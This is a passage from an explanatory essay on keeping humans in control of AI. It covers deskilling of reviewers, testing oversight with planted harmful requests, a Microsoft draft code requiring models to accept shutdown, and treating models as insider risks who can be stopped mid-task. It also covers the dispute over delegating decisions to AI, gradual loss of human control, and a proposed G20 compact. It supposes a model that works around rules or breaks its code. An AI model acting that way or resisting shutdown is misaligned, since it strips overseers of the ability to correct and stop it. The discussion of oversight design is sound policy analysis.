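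Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors had lost skill at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at the points that matter, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills up. An operator can also measure c directly. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice, and a firm could similarly mix harmful test requests in with its AI's real ones. If the reviewers approve most of the test requests, the firm should stop counting the review as a gate.

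### Which decisions should people keep?

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model's obedience to such a code, like its trained refusals, can't support an upper limit on harm.

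Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a different argument in October, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and make sure that an authorized person can always stop it mid-task. This can work even if the model breaks the code, as long as the means of stopping it is outside the model and somebody notices in time.

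A public argument about delegating decisions to AI began the following month. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its story. Amodei said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

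The distinction is clear for a single car, because the passenger still chooses where to go, but less clear when AI does many tasks. If AI drives all the cars, decides on loans and drafts the laws, each system is completing a task, but people may have little say left. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control this way, without anyone deciding that AI should govern.

It is easier to check whether people can take a task back than whether the task counts as governing. California could bar Waymo from freeways because nearly everyone there still drives or rides with someone who does. If most residents had given up driving, officials would hesitate to issue the same order because it would strand them. People who can still drive are a reserve, like the hand-operated switches in Ukraine's substations. Such reserves cost money every year and usually earn nothing, so a firm in a competitive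 market will be tempted to stop maintaining them.

A country that pays for such precautions alone may lose business to one that doesn't. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

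An agreement among the G20 would answer part of the competition argument, because restriction would burden all its members. Its effect would depend largely on its wording. A government could satisfy a general promise of human oversight with an official who approves every request without reviewing it, and other governments would find that hard to detect. A narrower promise, such as one to install the manual shutdowns that Gruetzemacher proposes for large energy systems, would be easier to check because an inspector could test them.
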